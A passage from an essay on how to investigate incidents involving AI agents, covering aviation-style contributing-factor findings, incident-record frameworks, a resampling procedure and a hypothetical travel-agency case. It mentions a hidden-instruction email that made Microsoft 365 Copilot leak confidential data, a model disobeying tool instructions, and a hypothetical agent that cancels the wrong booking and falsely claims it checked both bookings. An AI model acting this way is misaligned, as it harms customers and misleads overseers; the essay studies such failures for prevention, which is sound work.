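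Anthropic warns that the automated auditor running the exercise actively tries to bring out bad behaviour, so the measured rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test. The calculation also leaves out users and oversight. To include all four levels with one fault at each, somebody would have to measure 16 combinations of faults being present or absent, and nobody can rerun an event such as a manager not reading an email.

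It would be better to publish the underlying figures: 80% with both faults, 30% with a newer model on the open network, and an assumed 0% with the network sealed. Unlike the shares, these figures show how much each repair would help.

### A separate finding at each level

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates transport accidents, reports its findings separately and without shares. The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* calls something a contributing factor if at least one of these would probably have been true without it:

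- the accident would not have happened
- the consequences would have been less serious
- another contributing factor would not have existed

Investigators test whether a factor existed and, separately, whether it had an influence. They can still report a factor that fails the second test as an "other factor that increased risk". This category covers hazards that probably made no difference this time and hazards with too little evidence to decide. It would suit many of the problems companies find in training. Anthropic, for example, could list Mythos 5's faulty training tasks as hazards and remove them without claiming that they caused the incident.

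The bureau uses percentages only to define its words for confidence. "Likely" or "probable" means at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. These figures describe how sure the investigators are of a finding, not how much a factor contributed, so four factors can all be rated "very likely" and the percentages don't have to add up to 100%.

The coroner examining a 2005 plane crash in Queensland mostly approved of the bureau's methods, but questioned the 66% standard for findings about human behaviour and thought that highly relevant issues should not need the same level of proof as minor ones (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). This is a fair point, since a serious hazard may deserve a remedy even if there is only a 40% chance that it contributed to an accident. The bureau's category for other factors allows for such a remedy.

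A more serious weakness of separate findings is that four unranked findings could leave nobody obliged to act, which is known as the problem of many hands. The investigator can largely avoid this by ranking the remedies instead of the causes. A manager with money for two remedies needs to know which two would prevent the most harm, and can't work that out from shares of the blame.

### Which records each level needs

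An investigator needs different evidence to make a finding at each level. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what evidence to keep. It adapts methods for investigating human error and sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups.

System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include the training data, feedback and learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding (or harness). Contextual factors vary between uses and consist of the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent does under these conditions. It may overlook or misunderstand something, choose badly, or carry out a good choice incorrectly.

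Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, and the other two groups of factors lead to them. Ezell and colleagues use the term for visible mistakes, without implying that an agent thinks as a person does. For example, a coding agent may overlook existing code and plan to write a duplicate.

The table maps these groups onto the four levels. The framework has no category for oversight, so that row lists some records suggested by Sidhu and colleagues and others that the earlier cases show to be useful.

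| Level | Matching factors in the framework | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training data, feedback, learning methods | Training documentation, a log of changes to each version, access to the model |
| Deployment context | System prompt, scaffolding, tools, outside information, the operator's part of the task | System prompt, scaffolding logs, tool permissions and errors |
| User interaction | The user's part of the task and information | The user's messages, with times |
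| Oversight | None | Test results, alerts, complaints, escalation rules, who received each warning |

Cognitive errors have no separate row because they correspond to the active failure, which the findings at the four levels have to explain. The agent's written reasoning and actions can help with this at every level.

Here, the system prompt and scaffolding count as deployment context rather than as part of the framework's system group, because a business can change them without retraining the model. Ezell and colleagues accept that their categories overlap, and advise investigators to choose whichever one best helps them find a remedy.

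One of their cases shows how missing records can leave the cause of a failure unclear. Researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but public information doesn't show whether the model mistook the instructions for a genuine request or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The first would be a failure of understanding and the second a failure of decision-making, and they might need different training. An outsider would need to see the model's reasoning to tell which happened.

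Such records may not last long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with some approved business customers to normally store nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if somebody needs to investigate. They also suggest longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend money.

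Surprisingly, Ezell and colleagues' three groups include no category for oversight, although an aviation method they cite as a model covers "unsafe supervision" and organisational influences. An investigator who used only the three groups to analyse the Hugging Face attack could describe the agents in detail and still leave out the staff who let the test continue after a warning.

Later work partly fills this gap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes how insurers should handle AI agents, recommends that incident reports cover all three groups. It also recommends that investigators check whether human oversight and escalation were in place and working, and whether staff had come to rely on the agent too much.

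*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a protocol for one AI agent system that requires engineers to name a trigger, an "amplifier" that spread the fault, and a "concealer" that hid it until a person noticed. The concealer is usually a failure of oversight. In all 22 incidents studied, automated checks showed nothing wrong for a period, but the study included only such incidents, so it does not show how common they are. Sidhu and colleagues cite a broader analysis of generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Investigators should therefore check complaints as well as alerts.

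### A procedure for investigators

The following procedure combines these ideas with the hospital methods. It is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

1. **Fix the facts.** Save the transcript, model version, settings and tool replies before anybody repairs anything. Draw a timeline that separates what the logs show from what the model or the staff said about it.
2. **Ask the same question at each level.** What change would have prevented the harm or limited it? It should be a change that somebody could realistically have made. "None" is an acceptable answer.
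3. **Test the changes by resampling where possible**, first one at a time and then in plausible combinations.
4. **State confidence** that each factor existed and, separately, that it had an influence.
5. **Give each remedy an owner and a measure**, as RCA2 does.

Saving the transcript may not be enough for resampling. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends also keeping a copy of the files the agent was working with. Even then, investigators may have to simulate replies from outside services that have since changed.

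The question in the second step can lead investigators back to the simple causal chains that critics of RCA dislike, or to a list of broken rules. Asking it at all four levels reduces that risk, and testing combinations can show how the causes interacted. The protocol in *When Errors Become Narratives* adds another useful question: why did this happen now and not before? Often, several harmless-looking conditions, some of them old, coincided for the first time.

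Resampling needs a control, because any edit to a transcript may change what the model does. Anthropic's internal research model backed away from a real company in 5.5% of reruns, but in 14% when the researchers wrote a neutral opening for its next piece of reasoning. Researchers who test an opening that supplies a warning should therefore compare it with a neutral opening as well as with the unedited transcript. Anthropic also has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, since an AI grader that is too strict or too lenient will tend to make similar errors in both.

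### The cancelled hotel room

In a hypothetical case, a travel agency uses an AI agent that can look up and cancel bookings. A customer, Priya, tells the agent that the agency has charged her twice for a hotel and asks it to cancel the extra booking. In fact, her husband had used her account to book a second room for her parents. When the agent looks up the bookings, the overloaded system returns an empty list. The agent sees two identical payments, concludes that one is a duplicate, cancels the parents' room, and tells Priya that it has checked both bookings. When her parents arrive, the hotel is full.

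The case builds on an example from Ezell and colleagues, in which a support agent gives generic advice whenever a limit on requests stops it from seeing a customer's order history.

The agency first saves the conversation, the model version and the server logs. The investigator confirms from the logs that the booking system returned an empty list, so the agent's claim to have checked both bookings was false. The investigator then reruns the agent 200 times from the moment it received the list, changing one thing at a time.

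| Change | Wrong cancellations in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| A neutral sentence, as a control | 118 |
| The booking system returns both bookings | 2 |
| The system prompt no longer tells the agent to settle every request itself | 60 |
| A different model | 24 |
| Priya asks the agent to check before it cancels anything | 112 |

Leaving out the control, the four changes that could bear most on the case prevent 118, 60, 96 and 8 of the 120 cancellations. These add up to 282, more than twice the actual total, so the agency can't read the results as shares, but it can use them to choose a remedy.

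Judging oversight's share of the failure requires other evidence. Five customers had complained about wrong cancellations in the previous month, and the support team had recorded each complaint as a change of mind. Before launch, the agency had tested the agent only with a working booking system. The agency had once switched off the agent's refund tool within a day of noticing a similar pattern, so it would probably have acted on these complaints too if somebody had connected them.

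| Level | Finding | Contribution | Remedy and owner | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | The overloaded system returned an empty list instead of an error | Very likely | Software blocks any cancellation until the booking has loaded (head of engineering) | No cancellations in 500 tests with the system overloaded |
| Deployment context | The prompt discouraged the agent from asking a person for help | Very likely | Delete the instruction and add a way to transfer customers (product manager) | Share of failed look-ups that reach a person |
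| Training | The model tends to act when information is missing, for unknown reasons | Likely | Test other models and send the transcripts to the developer (product manager) | Wrong cancellations in the same reruns |
| User interaction | Priya called the second charge a duplicate | Unlikely | None | None |
| Oversight | Nobody connected five earlier complaints | Likely | Review disputed cancellations daily, with authority to switch off the tool (head of customer service) | Time from the second similar complaint to a decision |

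The finding about Priya is worth reporting even though it requires no remedy. Without it, the agency might tell customers to word their requests more carefully, which would make little difference. The fall from 120 to 112 could easily be due to chance.

The block on cancellations should come first, because it takes little effort to add and works even if the agent ignores its instructions. Telling the agent what to do when a look-up fails might also help, but it would be a weaker remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool and disobeyed when that tool was broken. It stopped disobeying once the instructions covered that situation.

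Replacing the model would cost more than the block and prevent fewer of these cancellations. But it might prevent mistakes with refunds or changed flights, which the block does not cover. The agency can find out by running both models on those tasks too.

The second step also includes identifying what would have limited the harm. The agency could hold every cancelled room for a day and email everyone named on the booking. Priya's parents could then have objected, whether the mistake came from the agent, the booking system or Priya herself. To check the combined effect of the remedies, the agency would count wrong cancellations per 10,000 requests over the next six months.

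### Cause, prevention and responsibility

Whatever contributed most to a failure may not be the easiest thing to change, and legal responsibility may lie elsewhere. In Priya's case, the model contributed a great deal, since replacing it prevented 96 of the 120 wrong cancellations. The easiest fix was a few lines in the agency's own software. Legal responsibility might depend mainly on what the agency had promised its customers and on its contract with the model's developer.

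A causal finding can't settle moral responsibility either. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports general agreement that a definition of moral responsibility has to include intention and knowledge as well as causation. Resampling mainly measures causation. The paper also warns that Shapley shares may place more blame on whoever contributes most to a joint task. If the agent handles 95% of the agency's requests, it will probably make most of the mistakes, even if it is more careful than the staff who handle the rest. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

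Keeping the questions separate also lets an investigation proceed while the moral one is unsettled. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, but they could still measure how much less harm another model did in the same position. They would need to settle that disagreement only to decide whether Mythos 5 knew it was doing wrong.

How easily someone could have prevented a failure is another separate question. The hotel could easily have kept a spare room for emergencies, but it had no duty to, so under the VA's rule, not keeping one would not count as a cause.

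The standard of proof may also differ. The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* explains that the bureau judges each factor by its effect on the next link in the chain, whereas inquiries into responsibility generally judge it by its effect on the accident. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a training reward led the travel agent's model to learn to guess, a 70% chance that this habit led it to assume a duplicate, and a 70% chance that the assumption led to the cancellation. If the three links are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only about 34%. The developer would have good reason to change the reward, even though a court might reasonably decline to hold the developer liable.

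If Priya's family claims compensation, the agency and the developer may have to agree on how much each pays. Percentages are appropriate for dividing that bill, and the parties can negotiate them without asking the investigator to claim falsely that the reruns measured them.
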